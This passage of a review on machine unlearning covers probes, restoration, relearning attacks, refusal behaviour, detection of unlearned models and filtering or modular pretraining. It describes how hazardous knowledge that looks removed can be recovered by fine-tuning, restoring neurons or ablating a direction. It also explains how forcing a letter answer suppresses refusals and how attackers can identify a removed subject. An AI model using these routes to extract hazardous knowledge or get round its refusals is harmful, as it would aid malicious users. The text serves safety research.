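Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly suppress the output. The Tiny-ImageNet column supports this, because the probe does almost twice as well on the edited models as on the reference. The CIFAR-10 results for random relabelling and SalUn support it too. The CIFAR-100 column doesn't, because there the reference scores higher than all the edited models and even the original, which had trained on the class.

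This is because the probe trains on labelled examples of the forgotten class, and features learned from the other 99 kinds of object evidently work very well for it too.

Gao and colleagues use neural collapse to explain how a network can keep a class's features but never predict that class. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in training, in which the feature vectors of each class cluster around their mean and the class means spread out at equal angles. Each class's weights in the output layer point in the same direction as its mean, so an image gets a high logit for a class when its features point that way too.

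Their proposition assumes that the class means stay fixed while gradient ascent changes the output layer. If $\mu_k$ is the mean of the forgotten class, the best output weights are then

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k \quad (i \neq k)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. In words, the forgotten class's weights turn round to point directly away from its own images, while the other classes' weights lean a little towards them. The forgotten images still form a tight cluster, but they can no longer get their old label.

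Because the class means are at equal angles, every retained class gets the same score on the forgotten mean, $\beta - \alpha/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the total number of classes. The proposition therefore explains why the model stops answering "cat", but not why "dog" becomes the default response. That preference must come from departures from perfect symmetry, such as a cat mean that lies closer to the dog mean than to the ship mean.

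Measurements on edited CIFAR-10 networks fit the proposition. The output weights stayed aligned with the class means for retained classes but moved away from the mean for the forgotten class. When random relabelling removed "airplane", the model's accuracy on airplanes fell to zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout the run.

Changing only the output layer was also enough to make a model appear to forget a class. With all earlier layers frozen, the resulting models correctly classified at most 0.01% of images from the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and 93% to 94% of the others. The features were unchanged, so the knowledge was certainly suppressed rather than erased, yet the usual scores were as good as those of full unlearning.

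As a remedy, Gao and colleagues tie each class's output weights to the current mean of that class's features, so that the output layer can't shift away from those features on its own. The results vary greatly between methods. With UNSIR on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy on forgotten images fell from 85% to 31%, though the model itself still recognised 13% of them. With random relabelling, the model still recognised 81%, so it had hardly forgotten the class. The paper treats a probe score below the reference's as a strength, but it is a drawback for someone trying to hide a deletion, because unusually poor features for one class are also evidence of the deletion.

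Yong and colleagues directly measured how far unlearned models are from retrained ones. They trained ten reference models on CIFAR-10 without the forgotten class, using different random seeds, to see how much retrained models differ from one another. They compared models using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree on which pairs of images are similar and equals 1 when their patterns of similarity match perfectly. On forgotten images, the reference models scored between about 0.78 and 0.84 against one another.

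The original model scored 0.58 against the references. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, scored 0.60, and two methods that work directly on the features scored 0.63. SCRUB scored 0.52, so it ended further from retraining than the original model. All four methods recognised almost none of the forgotten images and kept at least 96% accuracy on the rest. SCRUB and SSD also moved the average features of retained images in a direction partly opposed to that of retraining, a side effect that accuracy on those images doesn't show.

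However, a large distance from a network that never saw the class doesn't prove that knowledge survived. A method called Amnesiac scored only 0.09, far below the original model. It probably scrambled the features of forgotten images instead of preserving them. Another test is needed to find out why the networks differ.

### Restoring what the edit changed

A probe adds a new classifier, so a sceptic can attribute its success to that classifier. Restoration avoids this objection because it only puts back one of the network's original parts. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tried restoration on networks small enough to trace completely. Each network compresses 16 numbers, which represent the strengths of 16 features, into four and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. In the main experiment, features A and B point in opposite directions along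 one axis, so removing the axis would lose both.

Once the networks could reconstruct their inputs, Samanta and colleagues froze the compression stage and trained B's output towards zero. That output is

$$\hat{x}_B = \max(0,\; u_B \cdot h + b_B)$$

where $h$ is the compressed vector, $u_B$ holds the output weights and $b_B$ is a constant called the bias. The score inside the brackets still rose when B was present, but training had pushed it below zero for nearly every input. Putting $b_B$ back to its old value, with no other change, raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815, averaged over 100 networks. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, so the recovery was real but partial.

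A single bias can't have supplied the missing knowledge, because it adds the same amount to every score. This can lift scores above zero but can't change their order, so the network must already have ranked inputs with B above most inputs without it.

A larger output is not enough to show recovery. Another patch replaced the clipped score with its absolute value. Suppose the score is −0.1 for an input with only B and −0.5 for an input with only A. The patch turns these into 0.1 and 0.5, so the output for B is higher when B is absent. The patched network's AUC was 0.159, much worse than guessing, but a test using only inputs that contained B would have made the patch look successful.

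Restoring the bias recovered the knowledge less reliably in other networks. With an extra layer before the output, it gave an AUC of only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. In a version with a smoother activation function, there was no lost AUC to restore. Suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUC stayed at 0.85 because the tiny outputs were still in the right order.

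Restoration failed completely when the compression stage could change as fast as the output stage during suppression. Restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.501, and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 at the start, so the information was faint but not erased. It was also fragile, since adding a little noise to the compressed vector reduced that probe's AUC to 0.502.

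Samanta and colleagues traced the fading to training on the *other* outputs. Starting from suppressed networks, they trained only the 15 other outputs, with no loss on B at all. The size of B's contribution to the compressed vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B always absent from the inputs, the contribution didn't shrink. B had been interfering with the features that shared its space. Under simplifying assumptions, the interference adds

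$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

to the loss on the retained outputs. Here $v$ is B's contribution, $\sigma_B^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of outputs, and $H$ describes how strongly the retained outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of $v$ that disturb the retained outputs and leaves alone the parts that they ignore.

Training on a retain set can therefore do some of the erasing by itself. But the formula assumes that B is unrelated to the retained features, and the features of cats overlap with those of dogs. A cat feature that also helps the network recognise dogs would presumably survive, which fits the difficulty of separating entangled subjects.

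*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a restoration test to full-sized image classifiers. According to Samanta and colleagues, the test intervenes through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features.

### Neurons in language models

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for hidden knowledge in public language models that had unlearned the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, the study used 23 model versions and 1,987 multiple-choice questions.

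On the standard test, accuracy fell towards chance. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 versions, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The ranking in those versions was largely intact despite the low scores, as it was in the small networks, where the outputs were tiny but well ordered.

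This test involves no training, so it can't have taught the models anything. But "most" means only more than half, and guessing among four options would get a quarter right. There is also no comparison with a model retrained without the hazardous text, which might still rank many correct answers first because they sound right. The results from the 14 versions are good evidence that knowledge often survives, but weaker evidence of how much survives.

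Comparing neurons before and after unlearning gave some idea of how it works. The methods that do best on the standard test act like a backdoor, a reaction that only certain inputs trigger. Infobae reports that some neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text after unlearning than before, while staying weak on other text. In these models, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's running internal state, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. The stronger firing therefore adds extra signal, which disrupts the calculation of the answer. RMU's random vector is meant to have a similar effect.

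With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, which is meant to resist later fine-tuning, the model appears instead to retrieve the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, these methods amplify neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, typically by 3 to 50 times and in TAR's case by hundreds. That would explain why they also damage performance on unrelated text. Suppressing an answer this late would also fit the squeezing effect, because the next most likely answers remain available to replace it.

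In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state brought back lost answers. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so it matters which neurons are restored. However, restoring a neuron also restores its old weights, which may themselves contain some of the knowledge.

Another experiment avoids this objection. Unlearning had shifted the models' internal state on cybersecurity questions along one common direction. Shone and Dunlap removed only that direction from models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. This raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%, according to 凤凰网. Removing a direction adds nothing to the model, and one direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions.

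Both methods had started below half. If those percentages refer to the questions that the original models knew, the models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT would have been among the nine versions that failed the ranking test, even though most of their knowledge was recoverable. In that case, failing the test does not prove that the knowledge was erased.

These results don't measure danger directly. Infobae notes that the study didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, and Inc. Russia points out that the results don't show that complete removal is impossible. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also describes a gap between models that seem to have forgotten information and models from which that information is hard to recover.

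### Relearning, and whether the test teaches the answer

Relearning tests measure how quickly fine-tuning brings forgotten knowledge back. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks whose weights a person can read. Each network learned a logical formula such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)", where each bracketed clause stands for a concept. They removed a clause with one of three methods, tuned so that the network missed every example of that clause but still recognised the others. They then fine-tuned the network until it detected 80% of the removed clause's examples or reached 60 epochs (passes through the data).

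The table gives the median number of epochs and the cosine distance between the old and new weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular.

| Method | Distance from original weights | Fine-tuned on the missing clause | Fine-tuned only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 epochs | 37 epochs, and 54% of networks never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, and 17% never recovered |
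| Distillation into a new network without examples of the clause | about 1 | 17 epochs | None recovered |

Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the weights. Fine-tuning on other clauses then often restored the missing one, although the data contained no examples of it. The 80% score counts only hits, so a network that answered "yes" too often would also reach it.

The weights are better evidence. Kodama and colleagues split the change made by fine-tuning into two parts, one along the line between the erased and original weights and one perpendicular to it. For the task vector, the part along the line averaged 91% to 100% of the length of the change, so recovery evidently reversed the erasure. With four variables in a clause, a random change would average about 42%.

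A relearning test trains a model on the forgotten material, so it may teach the model that material instead of recovering knowledge the model still had. The distilled networks show this weakness. They never trained on the missing clause, so they serve as the retrained reference, yet they learned the clause from direct examples in 17 epochs. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises the same objection for language models.

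One response is to fine-tune retrained models on the same examples as the unlearned ones. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the epochs until each model recognised 90% of that class's test images.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained references | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
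| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D, one of the methods that work on features | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D recovered sooner than any reference and with much less damage to the other classes. The references also trained on five images, so SSD and POUR-D must have kept something of the forgotten class, though three runs per method is a small sample. SCRUB recovered fastest, but its result means little because it got every retained image wrong. The model had probably learned to label every image as the forgotten class, in which case the test itself created an attractor.

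Amnesiac never recovered the class, although most of the references learned it. This and its similarity score of 0.09 suggest that Amnesiac left the network less able to represent the class than a network that had never seen it. Amnesiac is the clearest case here of a method that did more than block the output, but it did so by moving the network further from the retrained reference.

Language models can rarely be compared with a reference. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) instead answered the objection by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could deduce from them. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The unlearning methods included gradient difference, RMU and training on all the wrong answers to each question, according to *The case for unlearning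 that removes information from LLM weights*. Fine-tuning may have made the models generally more likely to answer such questions, but the training data didn't contain the tested answers, so those must have come from the models' weights.

That figure is for facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger's results also suggest that unlearning looks more robust when the facts were learned through additional fine-tuning. Models learn TOFU's facts about invented authors this way, so a method that seems to erase those facts may only hide hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

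## Safety uses: what a default answer does and does not show

Facts that survive in a model's weights matter most for safety, because a common argument for unlearning hazardous knowledge depends on their absence:

1. Developers remove some hazardous knowledge from the model, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible.
2. Nobody can then draw that knowledge out of it, whether by clever prompting, by fine-tuning or in any other way.
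3. The model therefore can't use the knowledge to help a malicious user, or to pursue a harmful goal of its own.
4. So the model's ignorance limits the harm it can do, even if its refusals fail or its motives are bad.

A model that lacks a fact can't reveal it under any pressure. A safety case based on this is called an inability argument. Most other safeguards need the model to behave well or a monitor to catch it when it doesn't.

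A default response is evidence only that the model withholds the answer under the conditions of the test. If the model still has the knowledge, someone can extract it, as Deeb and Roger did by fine-tuning, and the model is safe only until someone does. That may be enough for a company that serves a model from its own computers, because it controls the weights and can watch for suspicious requests. It is much less reassuring once the weights are public and anyone can fine-tune them.

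The argument can also fail when the model has really lost the knowledge. A model with web search can look up a missing fact, a user can paste in a scientific paper that contains it, and a capable enough model may work it out from general biology. Removal should therefore help most with knowledge that is both hard to find and hard to derive.

### How the format of a test changes the answer

Researchers often measure hazardous knowledge by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, and take a score near 25% as a sign of ignorance. Some default responses produce that score regardless of what the model knows. For example, a model might always choose the same letter, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' NPO model may have done. Shone and Dunlap examined low-scoring models and found that most still often ranked the correct answer first.

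Multiple choice can also hide a default response, such as refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which had ordinary safety training but no unlearning. They removed the options from all 3,668 WMDP questions and reworded 830 of them to stand alone. By their counts, Llama refused about 10% of its open-ended attempts and Qwen about 1%. With the options restored and an instruction to output only a letter, both models almost always chose one. Llama did so even on questions it had refused in at least six of ten open-ended attempts, and its accuracy on those was about the same as on questions it had never refused.

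The instruction mattered more than the options. Nearly all of Llama's refusals begin with "I". On 154 questions that it usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice, the probability that its first word would be "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without the instruction, and about 0.05 when it included both.

Part of this is almost automatic, since a model that obeys an instruction to output one letter can't begin with "I". Measurements inside Llama are better evidence that the format affects refusal itself. Epifantsev and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations on refused and answered prompts as a "refusal direction", and measured how closely its activations on other questions pointed that way:

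| Prompts | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | 0.03 |
| Mostly refused WMDP questions, as multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11–0.12 |
| Clearly harmful prompts | 0.34 |

They also disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. This supports a causal role for those heads but leaves most of the missing refusals unexplained. In Qwen, disabling the equivalent heads didn't bring refusals back.

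Gu and colleagues found a similar gap in a model trained to say "I don't know" to unlearn hazardous biology. After training, it refused 15% of open-ended questions, up from 6%, while its multiple-choice accuracy went from 71.1% to 70.7%. (The paper calls this eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another.) The multiple-choice results showed that the knowledge was still available even though the model's behaviour on open-ended questions had changed.

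A high multiple-choice score is more informative than a low one. No default answer can produce 70% accuracy on varied questions, so a high score is good evidence that the model has the knowledge. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, favours one letter or has disrupted output.

### When is "I don't know" honest?

Gu and colleagues propose a standard for what an unlearned model should say instead. They count an answer about a forgotten subject as dishonest in three cases:

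- The model confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
- It makes up a substitute.
- It admits ignorance, then abandons that position when someone rephrases the question or mildly challenges it.

An honest unlearner must also have forgotten the subject and remain useful and honest about everything else. This standard of honesty conflicts with using a retrained model as the reference. Models trained without TOFU's forgotten authors invented names and book titles for them, so they would count as dishonest even though they were not concealing any knowledge.

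Made-up answers are most clearly dangerous when they concern medical facts. Vioxx was a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. When Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about it, an RMU model made up a description of the drug, and an NPO model repeated meaningless tokens.

To measure refusals, they asked each version of Zephyr 7B roughly 1,200 open-ended questions on hazardous biology. Whenever the model refused, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know. The table shows how often each version refused at first and how often it refused both times.

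| Version of Zephyr 7B | Refused at first | Kept to the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| ME+GD, which trains for maximum uncertainty | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| BLUR, an extension of RMU | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU alone didn't make the model more likely to answer that it didn't know. Refusal training did, but the model dropped more than half of those refusals when first challenged. ReVa, the group's own method, moves the activations for forgotten text towards the model's average state on 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has. Its refusals lasted longer, but in a separate test with paraphrased follow-ups, the refusal rate after RMU and ReVa still fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth.

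NPO and gradient difference failed the other half of the standard. After either method, Zephyr answered only 53 general-knowledge questions correctly, down from 1,591, and followed none of the test's instructions.

A model that agreed with everything would pass the follow-up test every time, because a "yes" to the question "Are you really sure you don't know?" counts as keeping to the refusal. The paraphrased follow-ups are harder to pass by agreeing.

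A more basic question is whether these models have lost the knowledge at all. When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa to the original Zephyr without RMU, the model still answered over 64% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They describe the result as superficial refusal, but the model refused less than 3% of the open-ended questions. The forgetting in the combined method must therefore have come from RMU, and Deeb and Roger recovered much of what RMU had apparently removed. Gu and colleagues didn't study relearning attacks in depth. If the knowledge is still in the weights, ReVa has made a false "I don't know" more consistent and therefore more convincing.

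### Recognising an unlearned model

An unusual default can also reveal that unlearning took place. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) unlearned WMDP's hazardous subjects from four language models and trained a classifier to tell each edited model's answers from the original's. Half the training questions came from WMDP and half from MMLU. They then tested the classifier on 355 new prompts from each of three sources, including UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

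| Model unlearned with RMU | Hazardous subjects | MMLU | Everyday conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% |
| Yi 34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

After NPO, accuracy was at least 98.8% for every model and prompt source. This is unsurprising, because NPO also damaged answers to ordinary questions. For example, the NPO version of Yi answered a question about public health policy with a string of placeholder tokens.

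RMU's effects on ordinary text were much subtler. A classifier given the model's final internal activations instead of its text still identified RMU models at least 98% of the time, even on everyday conversation. To get those activations, an attacker needs the weights or unusually broad access to the model.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The trend is clear in the table, but the four models come from different families and they tuned RMU separately for each, so size isn't the only difference between the models.

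The results come from comparing the unlearned model with the original, but a model retrained without hazardous text would also answer WMDP questions differently from the original. Detection on those questions therefore isn't necessarily a sign of damage. Incoherent answers and traces of unlearning on unrelated subjects are stronger evidence of damage.

A detector trained on one model sometimes worked on another. A classifier trained on Zephyr's internal activations recognised the RMU version of Yi 98.9% of the time, but one trained on Llama's did little better than guessing on the other three models. An attacker would therefore need either labelled examples from a similar model or a detector that happened to work on the target.

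Once an attacker knows that a model has undergone unlearning, its next-token probabilities can help show what the developers removed. Chen and colleagues measured their average entropy:

| Zephyr 7B | Hazardous subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.96 | 3.37 |
| RMU | 3.88 | 3.48 |
| NPO | 0.001 | 0.46 |

RMU spread the probability across more tokens on hazardous questions and barely changed the distribution on other questions. NPO put almost all the probability on one token for hazardous questions and also made the distribution more concentrated for ordinary ones. These averages don't show whether that token was the same for every question. NPO doesn't always concentrate the probability, since in Yi it raised the entropy on MMLU from 1.9 to 6.0.

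Chen and colleagues used four such statistics to tell, with over 70% accuracy, whether a prompt concerned the removed subject. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One of the four requires access to the original model for comparison. An attacker could try prompts on many subjects and look for the ones that trigger the unusual pattern. If the developers removed a private person's data, this could expose whose data it was. If they removed hazardous knowledge, it would show the attacker which models to fine-tune and on what, and fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back if it is only suppressed.

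### When the model unlearns a refusal

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests on many subjects, so refusal becomes a default response. Developers sometimes want to remove that default for one subject. A medical chatbot, for example, has to give advice that a general assistant might decline to give. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether NPO could do this without affecting refusals on other subjects. Their forget set was the model's own refusals in one area, and they measured refusal rates in seven areas.

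Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered Mistral 7B's refusal rate in that area from 67% to 6%. It also lowered the rate on general safety prompts from 94% to 64%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cybersecurity refusal rate fell from 93% to 10%, but the general safety rate fell only from 98% to 91%.

Unlearning the general safety refusals had much wider effects. The group tried to limit them by adding training on refusals from the other areas and on harmless requests, and the table also includes this attempt.

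| Model | Safety (the target) | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94% | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral, after unlearning | 37% | 10% | 40% | 97% |
| Mistral, with containment | 41% | 70% | 57% | 94% |
| Qwen, original | 98% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen, after unlearning | 18% | 13% | 62% | 71% |
| Qwen, with containment | 16% | 55% | 70% | 83% |

In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell by a larger proportion than the safety refusals that the researchers meant to remove. Containment fully restored the cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of the lost bias refusals. These are the best results from several mixtures of training data, so a developer who tried only one might do worse. MMLU accuracy fell by about one percentage point in Mistral and less in Qwen, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the drop in refusals.

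The spread roughly followed how the models represent the subjects. Before unlearning, Mistral's internal direction for cybersecurity was most similar to its activations on safety prompts, while its direction for safety overlapped with all the other areas. This is only a correlation across two interventions, but a similar overlap predicted damage to neighbours in Dolgova and Stich's classifiers.

NPO penalises an answer without supplying another. When Mushtaq and colleagues used it to unlearn Qwen's safety refusals by training a small set of added weights, Qwen wrote refusals in the form of computer code instead of refusing in the usual way or complying. They had to retrain the full model to get the results in the table.

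The term "emergent misalignment" in the title comes from an earlier finding that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues measured a milder effect, since a model that stops refusing isn't necessarily malicious. Their result still matters to anyone who relies on several safeguards, because editing a model's behavior on one subject can weaken its refusals on others that nobody retested.

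### Removal by design

If editing a trained model usually just suppresses knowledge, developers can instead try to produce a model whose weights never contained it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) shows why the weights matter even when the outputs look right. In its central experiment, two student models learned to copy the outputs of an "oracle", a model that never trained on the forget data. One student started from the weights of a model that had learned the forget data, and the other from random weights.

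Both students ended up with almost exactly the same output distribution as the oracle. When the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the forget data, the student that had started from the knowledgeable model recovered the capability quickly, while the other relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. Testing the students' answers before fine-tuning could not have predicted this difference.

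The experiment suggests a practical method in which developers apply ordinary unlearning and then train a new network from scratch to copy the result. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so they could apply unlearning just before that step. However, the new network has to learn everything else again, which gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive.

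Distillation also doesn't correct a bad default. If the unlearned model answers questions about pathogens with gibberish, and those questions are among the training prompts, the student will learn to produce gibberish too. The oracle experiment compared outputs by measuring the distance between probability distributions. A distance near zero shows that the students answered like the oracle, but it doesn't show what any of them answered.

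Data filtering avoids unlearning by removing hazardous text before training. A perfectly filtered model is a retrained reference, so evidence about those references applies to it. Both the oracle and the image classifiers that Yong and colleagues trained without one class relearned slowly.

Researchers have also examined what such models answer about the missing subject. The retrained classifiers' preference for "truck" shows that a model can strongly favor a default answer without knowing the subject. A concentrated default is therefore evidence of neither suppression nor erasure.

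Those references came from small datasets with clean labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that labelling harmful text is expensive at the scale of a large language model. Larger models also learn more from each example, so even a little hazardous text that the filter misses could teach them a dangerous capability. With filtering, a vetted vaccine researcher gets the same model as everyone else, without the hazardous knowledge, unless the developer trains a second one.

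*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a newer method meant to produce several filtered models from one training run. The team included researchers from Anthropic and its collaborator AE Studio.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes GRAM, which changes the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Each block has a large core module for general knowledge and a small auxiliary module for each category of restricted data. Each training text's label determines which modules process it and which of those learn from it. Text about dangerous pathogens, for example, would update the module for that subject but not the core. The developer can later switch that module off for the public and on for a trusted laboratory.

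A mixture-of-experts model learns which modules should process each token, whereas GRAM uses a fixed rule. This rule makes clear where restricted knowledge is supposed to go, but it requires developers to choose the categories before training. The modules can also interfere with one another. Training sometimes switches on auxiliary modules at random, and doing this too often harms general performance.

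According to AE Studio, one GRAM model can approximate several models that each had a different category of dangerous data filtered out, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. According to a summary of the paper by Roland and colleagues, GRAM also resists recovery by fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does, though the summary doesn't include a figure for how much better. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. It hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

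The comparison with filtered models suits an inability argument because it concerns what the model can do with a module switched off. How the model responds to questions about the missing subject is a separate matter. The core has no trained replacement answer for that subject, so if it resembles a filtered model, it should make plausible guesses from general knowledge. A developer who wanted it to admit ignorance would have to train that response separately.
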